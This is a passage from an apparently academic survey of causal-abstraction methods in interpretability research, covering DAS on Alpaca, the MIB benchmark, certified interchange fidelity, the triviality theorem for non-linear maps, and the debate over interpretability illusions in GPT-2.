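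Each layer of Alpaca has 4,096 dimensions for every word or piece of a word, so trying each possible k would have taken too long. Wu and colleagues therefore let gradient descent choose k as well. During training, each rotated coordinate takes a mixture of the base's and the source's values, and the mixture gradually shifts until the value comes entirely from one or the other.

They tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

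- One checks whether the price is above the lower limit, stores the result, and leaves the rest to the final step.
- Another also stores whether the price is below the upper limit, and says yes if both checks succeed.
- A third finds the midpoint of the two limits and says yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range. For 1.30 and 8.55, the midpoint is 4.925 and half the width is 3.625.
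- The last stores the two limits as a single item and compares the price with it at the end.

Suppose the base has limits of 1.30 and 8.55 and a price of 3.50, and the source has limits of 2.00 and 7.00 and a price of 9.50. If the second algorithm is right, copying the result of the upper-limit check from the source should change Alpaca's answer from yes to no, while copying the result of the lower-limit check should leave it unchanged.

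| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Both limits | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Limits as one item | 72% | about 60% |

The algorithms that check the limits fit about as well as Alpaca's accuracy allows. IIA can exceed that accuracy, because a swap sometimes puts the network into a better state than it would reach by itself. The lower-limit algorithm scores highest, but this is no reason to think that Alpaca ignores the upper limit. That algorithm is a coarser version of the one with both checks, so it makes fewer predictions that can fail.

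Each check took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions. The checks appeared around the tenth layer, shortly after the price, and Alpaca later copied them to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer. Wu and colleagues also ran the search on an untrained model with random weights and reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent, although always guessing the most common answer gives 66 per cent. The untrained model's IIA fell to 0 when they changed the prompts.

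The matches in Alpaca held under such changes. A rotation that Wu and colleagues learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 95 per cent with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The algorithm with both checks scored 83 per cent when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and it did equally well when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

### A common benchmark

These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. For some years, each group tested its own method on its own tasks, so it was hard to tell which worked best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks. These include adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The final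 scores come from examples that entrants can't see, which include new names and objects for the sentence task.

One part of the benchmark asks entrants to find a given causal variable inside a language model. They submit a location and a way of redescribing the activity there, and the organisers check whether swaps change the model's behaviour as predicted. DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, did no better than the model's own units. DAS had the advantage of learning from examples of what the variable should do, while sparse autoencoders learn their directions without information about which variable researchers will look for. The result suggests that this information matters a great deal when researchers have a definite algorithm in mind. It is weaker evidence about how useful sparse autoencoders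 are for coming up with hypotheses.

The benchmark also shows that the test applies only when the model can do the task. GPT-2 Small got none of the additions right, so it has no successful method of adding to explain. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, got 96 per cent right.

Researchers competed on the same benchmark in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used non-linear functions in training found causal variables substantially better than before. The triviality theorem makes this gain hard to interpret.

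### Other answers to which interventions count

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes only swaps that should leave the network's answer unchanged if the hypothesis is right, whereas interchange tests also include swaps that should change it. For example, if the hypothesis is the circuit that compares pairs and the input is 1, 1, 1, 0, the tester may replace the values that stand for B1 with those from any input whose first pair also matches, and the values that stand for B2 with those from any input whose second pair also differs. Any part of the network that the hypothesis leaves out receives values from an unrelated input. The hypothesis survives if the network then does the task as well as before.

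The hand-built network passes this test, but M* fails it if D2 stands for B2, because D2 holds the final answer. Among inputs whose second pair differs, D2 is 1 as often as 0, so the swap makes the output wrong half the time.

In causal scrubbing, the algorithm only determines which swaps are allowed, so it doesn't need to be run under interventions. However, a hypothesis can pass trivially if it is too detailed. If someone claims that the exact values of all four inputs matter at every stage, the only permitted source is the base itself and the claim can't fail. In another way, causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary swap. When several later parts of the network read the same variable, it can give each of them a value from a different input, creating mixtures that an ordinary swap can't produce. The number of separate routes can grow exponentially, so the full test can take a lot of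 computation.

Path patching, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes a value along only one route. In the hand-built network, H3 and H4 influence the output through K1 and K2 and also through K4. Suppose the source's second pair matches, so its H3 and H4 are both 0.

| Which units receive the source's H3 and H4 | Output for base 1, 1, 1, 0 | Output for base 1, 0, 1, 0 |
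|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 (C = 0) | 0 (C = 1) |
| K1 and K2 only | 0 (C = 1) | 0 (C = 1) |
| K4 only | 1 (C = 0) | 0 (C = 1) |
| All of them | 0 (C = 1) | 0.01 (C = 0) |

Changing K1 and K2 is enough to reverse the answer for the first base, but neither route is enough by itself for the second. The circuit that compares pairs implies nothing about this, because it has a single connection from B2 to C. Path patching therefore helps show how a network carries a result forward, whereas an interchange test is used to check whether the result is there and has the right effect.

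Even for one kind of swap, the choice of source inputs affects what a test shows. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the source for the sentence about Mary and John replaces a name with a random one, the model only has to tell the right name from a random name, which is easier than choosing between the two people in the sentence.

### What a sample of swaps can guarantee

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that a perfect IIA for all variables means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. In practice, a score covers only the swaps that someone ran. We could try all 256 pairs of base and source for the circuit with four binary inputs. But Alpaca's prompts contain three prices with two decimals each, and the experiment's restrictions on their range leave about 250 million possible prompts, or more than 6 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

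Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the problem as one of statistical estimation. The researcher first states how to draw the inputs and the interventions. The true fidelity is then the average score over everything that this procedure could draw, and the swaps that the researcher runs are a sample. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the measured share is, with 95 per cent confidence, within

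√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true one. For 1,000 swaps the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 90 per cent would mean a true value between about 86 and 94.

Researchers seldom fix the number of swaps in advance. They check the score as it comes in, and if they stop when it looks good, the formula no longer holds. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however often researchers check. The simplest kind accounts for a check after every swap and widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points.

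A more efficient kind of interval relies on imaginary bets. For each candidate value of the fidelity, say 90 per cent, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets before each swap on whether the score will be above or below that value. If 90 per cent is the true value, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval consists of all the candidates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. If the scores hardly vary, wrong candidates drop out quickly.

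Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions of it. One version kept only the 256 units that varied most in a 512-unit layer. When the test replaced each of these units' values with its value on another image with probability 0.1, the simplified version agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the true rate of agreement was at least 90 per cent, while the simpler intervals needed 1,141. When the probability of replacing each value was 0.5, agreement fell to 69 per cent. Each figure measures the simplification's fidelity only for that way of drawing interventions.

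The method can also keep researchers from reading too much into small differences. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, Asiaee tested groups of 3 to 13 of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the components that move information between words. For every group, restoring only the activity of its heads recovered an average of 96 to 97 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name. Betting certified a recovery of at least 95 per cent for each group, after 840 tests for the smallest and 357 for the largest.

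As Asiaee acknowledges, such a certificate does not guarantee that the score measures the right thing or that the algorithm describes the network's real causal structure. It also assumes that the researcher did not pick the best of many candidates. The scores for Alpaca are the best over several layers, prompt positions and random starting points, so an interval calculated for the best one alone would be too optimistic. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates, and another is to test the best candidate again on new swaps.

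### What the matched states represent

If part of a network holds the result of comparing a pair, we might want to say that it represents whether the pair matches. In their account of explanation, Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for this. An internal state represents a property, in the context of a task, if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

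Models often contain information they don't use. In M*, D1 always indicates whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the model depends on it. Recording D1 would show that it carries this information, but only an intervention would show that the model doesn't use it. In the network trained on hierarchical equality, swapping values along the learned directions changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, so those directions carry the information and the network uses it.

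Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, for example that an input stands for a face. The states in between then get their meaning from their causal role, which the algorithm describes. The assumption is weaker than it may seem for Alpaca, whose inputs are words people already use to talk about prices. It is stronger for a brain, because someone would first have to explain how activity in the visual system comes to stand for a face.

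The condition about misrepresentation is the hardest to apply because what counts as a mistake depends on which algorithm we ascribe to the system, as with the network that treats one unequal pair as equal. If Alpaca says yes when the upper limit is 8.55 and the price is 8.60, it may have wrongly registered the price as below the limit, or it may be correctly running an algorithm that makes an exception for these numbers.

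Wu and colleagues have some evidence for the first description. On 1,000 examples Alpaca had answered wrongly, the algorithm with both checks still correctly predicted the results of 71 per cent of swaps, compared with 88 per cent on examples it had answered rightly. Swaps also worked best at much the same layers and positions in both sets. This suggests that Alpaca uses the same machinery in both cases and sometimes narrowly misses the right answer. Adding a special rule for each exception would raise the score, but it would not explain why the errors occur or help predict new ones.

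Interchange could also help locate an error. If the state that holds the upper-limit check is wrong, copying it into another run should reproduce the mistake there. If the copied state has the effect of a correct check, the mistake must arise later, perhaps when Alpaca turns the result into a word. It would be natural to say that the state misrepresents the price in the first case, but not in the second.

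### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The algorithm with exceptions and the one without them lead us to expect different things on untested inputs. Wu and colleagues changed Alpaca's prompt and ran the swaps again, which tests only whether the match between the model and an algorithm persists. A harder test is whether knowing the match lets us predict when the model will answer correctly.

Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this second kind on variants of the price task that use Turkish lira, and there the match did help with prediction. The reasoning might be that if the directions that hold the lower-limit check take one of their usual values, the model has probably treated the lira like dollars, and we can expect a correct answer. If they take some other value, the model may be using a different method or none, and its accuracy on dollars is a poor guide to its accuracy on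 lira.

Such predictions could fail even when the algorithm is right. Geiger and colleagues warn that methods like DAS, which learn from examples, may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in training, and that this risk grows as the methods become more powerful. Knowing the algorithm also does not tell us which new inputs the model will use it on. Alpaca checks a price against two limits, but we don't know from this whether it will do the same when someone writes "three dollars fifty".

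## Networks with random weights that pass the test: the triviality theorem

The searches for two comparisons in a trained network and for two price checks in Alpaca used only rotations, but under the definition of abstraction-under-translation, any one-to-one redescription of a network's states counts as a translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to rotations. They proved that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that does the task, some alignment map matches the two. They also fitted flexible maps to networks with random weights, and some of these maps scored 100 per cent.

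### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including swaps of several variables at once and swaps whose source run someone has already altered. The alignment map may use a different invertible function in each layer, however complicated. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended.
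2. Different inputs always put a layer into different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it, without a tie between answers.
4. The network is big enough. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own unit, with causes in earlier layers than their effects, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

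The possible sentences and digital images are countable, but the networks for hierarchical equality take arbitrary real numbers as inputs. Sutter and colleagues concede that the assumption of countable inputs fails for these networks.

They prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if we ignore rounding. The chance that two different inputs lead to exactly the same state is zero, and there are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the chance that even one pair does so is also zero. In their small trained networks, they found no two inputs that shared a state.

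The hand-built network does lose information, since H1 and H2 are both 0 whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1. Suppose an algorithm stores the first digit, A1, and compares it with A2 later. The bases 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 put the first hidden layer into the same state. If we copy A1 = 0 from one source into both, the algorithm returns 0 for the first base and 1 for the second. No operation on the layer can produce both answers from one state, so this algorithm can't be matched to that layer.

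The lookup table for sums failed the assumption about answers because none of its rows held a 7. Language models could fail it too, because a model with more words in its vocabulary than dimensions in its last layer may never be able to rank some words first. Researchers who looked for such words in 2022 found them rare in practice.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network with a hidden layer of two units gives the correct output for all 16 inputs of the circuit that compares pairs. Each input is numbered by reading its digits in binary, so 1, 1, 1, 0 is 14 and 0, 1, 0, 0 is 4.

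The alignment map φ turns the layer's two values into two new ones. We choose φ so that it maps the state that input *n* produces to the pair (*n*, *n*), which is possible because the 16 inputs produce 16 different states. Each new coordinate then identifies the input on its own. We use the first coordinate to represent B1, assigning to each number *n* the value that B1 has on input *n*, and keep the second as a spare.

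Now we copy B1 from source 4 into base 14. The pair becomes (4, 14), and the network continues from the state φ⁻¹(4, 14). No input produces a pair of different numbers, so we can still choose this state. B1 is 0 on the source and B2 is 0 on the base, so the circuit returns 1, and we pick an unused state from which the network also outputs 1. We do this for all 240 pairs of different inputs, matching the circuit's output each time.

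There are always enough unused states. The network's output changes continuously, so if one state clearly leads to the answer 1, so does every state in a small region around it. That region contains uncountably many states, while there are only countably many swaps to assign states to. A final step extends φ to all remaining states so that it is invertible everywhere. If the algorithm's variables need several layers, we repeat the construction in each one, using the spare coordinate to carry a full record of the inputs and earlier swaps.

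The construction also works for other algorithms, without any change to the network. If we use M* and let the first coordinate stand for D2, the same swap should return the source's answer, 0, so we pick a state that leads to 0. The pair (4, 14) works like the address of an entry in a table, and whoever builds the map fills in the entries by running the algorithm. Putnam could label his rock's states freely because they never recur, and the map's builder has the same freedom because no two inputs share a state.

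### Fitting maps to trained and untrained networks

The proof gives no reason to think anyone could find such a map by training. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map, each suited to a different view of how networks store information.

The identity map leaves the units unchanged, which suits the view that individual units have a special role. A search then assigns units to each variable one at a time. The linear map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, as in distributed alignment search. It suits the view that variables lie along directions in a layer.

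The third map is a reversible neural network. It splits a layer's values into two halves, *a* and *b*, replaces *a* with *a* + F(*b*), and then replaces *b* with *b* + G(new *a*), where F and G are small trained networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the original values for any F and G. Stacking more of these steps makes the map more flexible.

The first test used the hierarchical equality task and a trained network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the algorithm with two comparisons scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, much as in the earlier experiments with rotations. When the map was a reversible network of ten layers, the algorithm scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. So the earlier conclusion about where the trained network represents the comparisons depended on the restriction to rotations.

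For language, they used sentences such as one in which John gives an apple to Mary. Their algorithm records in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models saved at many stages of training.

| Network | Can it do the task? | Map | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hierarchical equality, two comparisons | Yes | Reversible network | Near 100% in every layer |
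| Trained on hierarchical equality, identity of the first object | Yes | All three kinds | About 50% |
| Untrained, two comparisons | No | Most flexible reversible network | Over 80% |
| Pythia, untrained, all sizes tested | No | Reversible network | 100% or close to it |
| Pythia, trained, 31 and 70 million weights | No | Reversible network | Lower than when untrained |
| Pythia, trained, 410 million weights | Yes | Reversible network | Near 100% |

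When Wu and colleagues tested untrained Alpaca with rotations, it scored little better than guessing. This contrast with the trained model made the untrained one a useful control, but the contrast disappeared with flexible maps.

The small Pythia models fit the algorithm worse after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models' internal states bunch together along a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information. This explanation fits the proof, which requires the network to keep different inputs distinct but doesn't require it to have learned anything.

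### Why random networks are not examples of the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to an untrained network, because such a network doesn't do the task. An untrained network can still score 100 per cent because the map in the proof determines the outcome of every swap between different inputs. The theorem requires the network to be right only in runs without a swap, which the map can't affect because translating a state and then translating it back leaves it unchanged.

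Suppose an untrained network answers 1 to all 16 inputs, although other internal states would make it answer 0. Its accuracy is 50 per cent. The construction above can still make all 240 swaps between different inputs come out as predicted. When the base and source are the same input, the network gives its usual answer, which is right for 8 of the 16. The IIA is therefore 248 out of 256, or about 97 per cent, and it would be 100 per cent if we never paired an input with itself.

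Such a network doesn't implement the algorithm on Geiger and colleagues' definition, because an exact transformation must also hold when we set only the inputs, and in that case the network is wrong half the time. Researchers who report a high IIA should therefore always report the network's ordinary accuracy too. In some experiments even linear maps reached an IIA above the network's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the map may have learned the task.

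The experiments also go beyond the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists for a network that does the task, but not that training on a sample of swaps will find it or that the trained map will work on other swaps. Here, training found such maps, and they worked on new swaps, at least when the new examples were of the same kind as the old ones. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalized.

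The exception is the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, which stays at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was not powerful enough, since further experiments suggested that the hidden states do encode the first object. If they are right, the failure is due more to the search than to the trained network. In reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the required maps. That is true of this algorithm, but not of the one with two comparisons or the one for names.

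### Permitting only linear maps

The construction in the proof fails if only rotations are allowed. A rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable angles, so it can't place each mixed state independently. If networks store their variables linearly, researchers lose nothing by using only rotations, and the theorem isn't a problem for them.

Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax, board games and judgments of truth. These studies assumed that any variables would be stored linearly, so their successes show that linear storage is common but not that it is universal. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they map brain recordings to models. They reason that if a weighted sum can extract information, later parts of the system can probably use it easily. Some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear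 maps are too permissive, and others think they are too restrictive.

The evidence against linear storage is of several kinds:

- In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues recovered sentence structure from language models better with a non-linear method than with a linear one that had the same number of parameters. Their result concerns what information the states contain, and a model may not use all of it.
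- The "onion" representations in small recurrent networks resist any rotation. Róbert Csordás and colleagues intervened on them, so this is evidence about use, but they had trained the networks for the purpose.
- Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the layer, so that copying both of its coordinates changes Tuesday to Friday. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued in 2024 that "linear" should mean that features add and scale, not that each has just one dimension. On that reading these cases are linear.

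A network trained on the board game Othello shows that the choice of variables can matter. Researchers first reported that it represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by describing each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white.

Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, say that evidence for non-linear encoding is growing and think it justifies non-linear maps. These assessments are compatible, because much of the evidence concerns small networks, or information that models contain but have not been shown to use. *Parasite Features* also weakens the case for linear maps as a safeguard by arguing that even rotations can fit features that play no part in the model's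 normal working.

Unlike rotations, which preserve length, general invertible linear maps can stretch some directions and shrink others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps between a layer and the possible outputs, but doesn't allow them to lengthen any vector. This prevents them from amplifying a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal.

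Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables like those in the onion networks, but if they allow every map, they will find whatever they look for. Causal abstraction alone can't show how networks store information, because the method already requires an assumption about that. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the scores of linear maps rose with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible maps scored near 100 per cent throughout. This inclines Sutter and colleagues towards the linear view, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

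### Maps that work on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, since building it takes perfect knowledge of the network and of every swap. If a map is learned from a sample, testing it on other inputs might show that it is overfitted. When they fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low, so this test would have caught maps that seemed perfect on the original names.

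A high score on new inputs is therefore more informative than a high score on familiar names. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes new names and objects among its hidden examples. A non-linear method that scores well on those has done something that this map did not.

Generalisation is better treated as evidence of implementation than as part of its definition. By the theorem, some map fits all countably many inputs, including untested ones, so requiring that a map work on every input excludes nothing. Generalisation is a meaningful test only for a map that a particular method has learned from particular examples. If the definition of implementation included that test, whether a network runs an algorithm would depend on the researcher's training procedure.

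### Simple maps

Another response is to penalize complex maps. The map in the proof needs a separately chosen state for every ordered pair of different inputs. That is 240 states for 16 inputs and 999,000 for 1,000 inputs, whereas a rotation has the same few angles regardless of the number of inputs. If an explanation needs a million stored answers, the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network.

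Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's internal state. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable by itself. Critics proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues judge that the debate was never resolved.

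If a rotation scores 90 per cent and an eight-layer map scores 100, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how much added complexity in the map the extra 10 points justify. Geiger and colleagues' preference for simple algorithms doesn't settle this either, because it concerns the algorithm, and here the complexity is in the map.

Comparing networks seems more promising than seeking one correct penalty. Sutter and colleagues could match the algorithm for names to the 410-million-weight Pythia model at every stage of training, and before training began, using maps with eight layers. Maps with one or two layers were enough only late in training. The algorithm and the kind of map stayed the same, so the drop in the number of layers needed must be due to changes that training made to the model. This drop doesn't establish that the model runs the algorithm, since many other algorithms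 might also have become easier to match.

### Fixing the blocks first

In the proof, we choose the new coordinates after we know the algorithm. Someone could instead fix the groups of coordinates by a method that doesn't use the algorithm, then test whether the algorithm fits them. This requires the groups to be identifiable, meaning that the data and some stated assumptions determine them up to harmless differences, such as their order and the coding within each group.

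Zaghw and colleagues connect identifiability to constructive abstraction. They don't present this as an answer to the theorem, but one of their examples shows why it could be one. Suppose two groups hold one binary value each, X1 and X2, and someone redescribes these values as Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ, and Y2, which equals X2. Setting X1 to 0 now means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, instead of setting a variable to a constant. Working out X1 also requires both new variables. The translation of M* into the circuit that compares pairs mixes D1 and D2 in this way, so if D1 and D2 were the identified groups, M* would not implement the circuit. The map in the proof mixes far more, because each of its coordinates records the whole state.

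Fixed groups still don't guarantee that a match is meaningful. Another example from the same paper has four binary variables, and the algorithm needs to know only whether X1 and X2 differ and whether X3 and X4 differ. If we flip both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1, we mix the two groups, but X1 and X2 still differ in the same cases. The algorithm fits the mixed groups as well as the original ones, so we can't tell from the fit which are right.

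The larger limitation is that the guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data arose. Existing results rest on the assumption, for instance, that an image is the sum of separate contributions from the factors behind it. Nobody knows whether something similar holds for the text used to train a language model. A network may also compute things that are not among the factors behind its data, such as the carry in a sum.

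### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues don't think the theorem refutes their account. As with M*, they point out that the map lets an interventionist control the system and get the right answer to every question the algorithm raises. They see the proof as a recipe for constructing the interventions, and compare the theorem to results in control theory according to which any system that regulates its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

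They therefore keep a minimal notion of implementation and deny that every true implementation claim explains much. In their view, an algorithm explains a system when it helps us predict what the system will do on untried inputs or after further training. For that, the system must store the algorithm's variables in a way native to how it works, so that new inputs reach the same variables. One could also exclude the strange maps by appealing to natural properties or to representation, but that would need a basis other than interventionism.

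The drawback of this answer is that, for a network that meets the first four assumptions, implementing an algorithm under arbitrary translations is the same as giving the algorithm's answers. If the answers agree, the theorem guarantees a map, and if they disagree, the match already fails on undisturbed runs. A large enough network that sorts lists correctly would implement bubble sort and every other sorting method that fits into it. The minimal notion still excludes untrained Pythia, but it doesn't capture how a system reaches its answers, which is what made implementation interesting.

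The claim about control is also weaker than it sounds. In the example with 16 inputs, whoever sets B1 must first work out the circuit's answer and then put the network into a state that gives it, which they could do without mentioning B1. A rotation, by contrast, has few adjustable parts but still has the predicted effect in hundreds of thousands of swaps, so most of that regularity must come from the network itself.

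Predicting behavior on new inputs can't be all that separates the explanatory algorithms from the rest. The adder and the lookup table receive only 16 inputs, so there is nothing new to predict, and neither device learns. Yet we can use the adding algorithm to predict how damage will affect the adder, but we can't use it to do the same for the table. Geiger and colleagues could require explanations to cover damage, which would fit their emphasis on further training. But they would then have to state which changes to a system count, much as Chalmers had to ask which circumstances a computer must withstand.

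Geiger and colleagues' thesis also depends heavily on the phrase "native to how the system works", which correctly allows a scaling map for the onion networks and a rotation for the network that compares pairs. They don't define the phrase, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Until we know more about how a system learns, a claim of implementation is clearer if it names the permitted maps, for example "this network implements the two-comparison algorithm under rotations". Their thesis already allows for specifying such a class of maps. Sutter and colleagues likewise advise researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps if they have reason to think the variables are linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy trades off against complexity.

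A circuit can also explain a network's behaviour when the network doesn't implement it. The circuit that compares pairs may best explain the behaviour of the network that treats one unequal pair as equal, although that network doesn't strictly implement the circuit under any translation.

This division of labour may be enough for cognitive science, since researchers want explanations and can choose them to suit their questions, but it suits computational functionalism less well. If performing the right computation is enough for pain, then on the minimal notion every system that is large enough, has the right inputs and outputs, and meets the theorem's other assumptions would feel pain. If only explanatory algorithms count, whether a creature is in pain would seem to depend partly on what someone wants to predict. A functionalist needs a restriction on maps that doesn't depend on anyone's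 interests.

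## Features that pass the test but are not used: illusions and off-distribution interventions

Allowing only rotations blocks the construction used to prove the triviality theorem, but a rotation can still match an algorithm's variable to a part of the network that does nothing in ordinary runs.

Consider a network that receives a number x and outputs the same number. A direct connection carries x to the output. Beside it sit two units, U and V. U copies x, but nothing reads U. V is 0 on every input, but the output adds twice its value to what the direct connection delivers:

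output = x + 2V.

Suppose we want to know whether these two units hold the number that the network outputs. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5.

| What we copy from the source into the base run | U | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| U | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| V | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum U + V, keeping the difference U − V | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The last row describes the units by their sum and difference, which is a rotation and a change of scale. The sum is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Setting it to 5 while the difference stays at 1 makes V equal to 2, and the network gives the source's answer. This works for every pair of inputs, so if the sum stands for a variable that holds x, the IIA is 100 per cent. We can also set the sum to any number, and the network will output that number. Yet we could delete both units without changing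 any of the network's answers.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and the example simplifies one of theirs. In their terms, U is causally disconnected, because no value of U affects the output. V is dormant, because the values it takes in ordinary runs make no difference to the output but other values would. Copying the sum uses the variation in U to push V to one of those other values, which changes the output.

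### An idle block in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels along the residual stream, a running total that every component reads from and adds to, which corresponds to the direct connection. Layer 8 also contains a block of 3,072 units that seemed to contribute little to the task. The weights from this block to the residual stream reduce its output to 768 values, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the block's state have no effect on the rest of the model.

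Using distributed alignment search, they found one direction in this block and another in the residual stream just after it. They then copied the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. The model normally favours that name by odds of about 33 to 1. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely, and a larger one reverses the preference.

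| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

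Copying only along the direction in the block would lower odds of 33:1 in favor of the right name to between 6:1 and 7:1. But copying the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name, much as copying both U and V had no effect. Removing the ignored part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

Makelov and colleagues suspect that such directions are common. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the direction can't depend on anything the block has learned. They argue that nearly every block between two communicating parts of a model should contain such a direction.

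They found the same pattern when a larger GPT-2 recalled facts. Copying along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared under the same two checks. They also showed that a well-known fact-editing method, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention. This would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

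### Whether ignored directions are a fault

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The earlier layers of a network need not write only in directions that the later layers read, so a direction that really carries a variable will usually lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. This is no reason to dismiss the direction.

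They support this with Makelov and colleagues' own example, in which the direct connection passes through a third unit, W, in the same layer as U and V. The output is 2V + W, and W seems the obvious place where the network holds x. But because the output depends only on 2V + W, a step of 1 along W splits into a part that changes the output (0.4 in V and 0.2 in W) and a part that doesn't (−0.4 in V and 0.8 in W). If we copy along only the part that changes the output, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The check that ruled out the direction in GPT-2 would therefore also rule out W.

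This calculation keeps the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues copy along the line that the part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues claim that rescaling would count even more heavily against W, but it gives an output of 5, so W passes. But the sum U + V also passes, because its remaining part spans the same line. With all three units in one layer, the check can't distinguish W from the sum. It can if we treat U and V as a separate component, because the only part of the sum that matters is V, and copying V does nothing.

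The dispute is therefore about where one component ends and another begins. Let S be the sum and D the difference. Since 2V is S − D, the output is S − D + W. In an ordinary run, S, D and W each equal x. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network copies its input in more than one way, and that an abstraction may use either copy. Makelov and colleagues accept that the sum looks perfectly meaningful after a suitable rotation of all three units. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix the block with the residual stream, and they think this would make explanations less principled because different components have different functions. They also doubt that it is common for strong signals to cancel almost exactly.

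Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. GPT-2 gets these sentences right 91.6 per cent of the time, and the swaps in the block changed at most 4.2 per cent of its answers. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may share the signal, so a component that shifts nearly half of the preference matters. Even so, a researcher relying on IIA would be unlikely to have claimed a discovery here. The objection is weaker for the factual-recall experiments, because those swaps did change the model's answers.

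### A noun's gender and a verb's number

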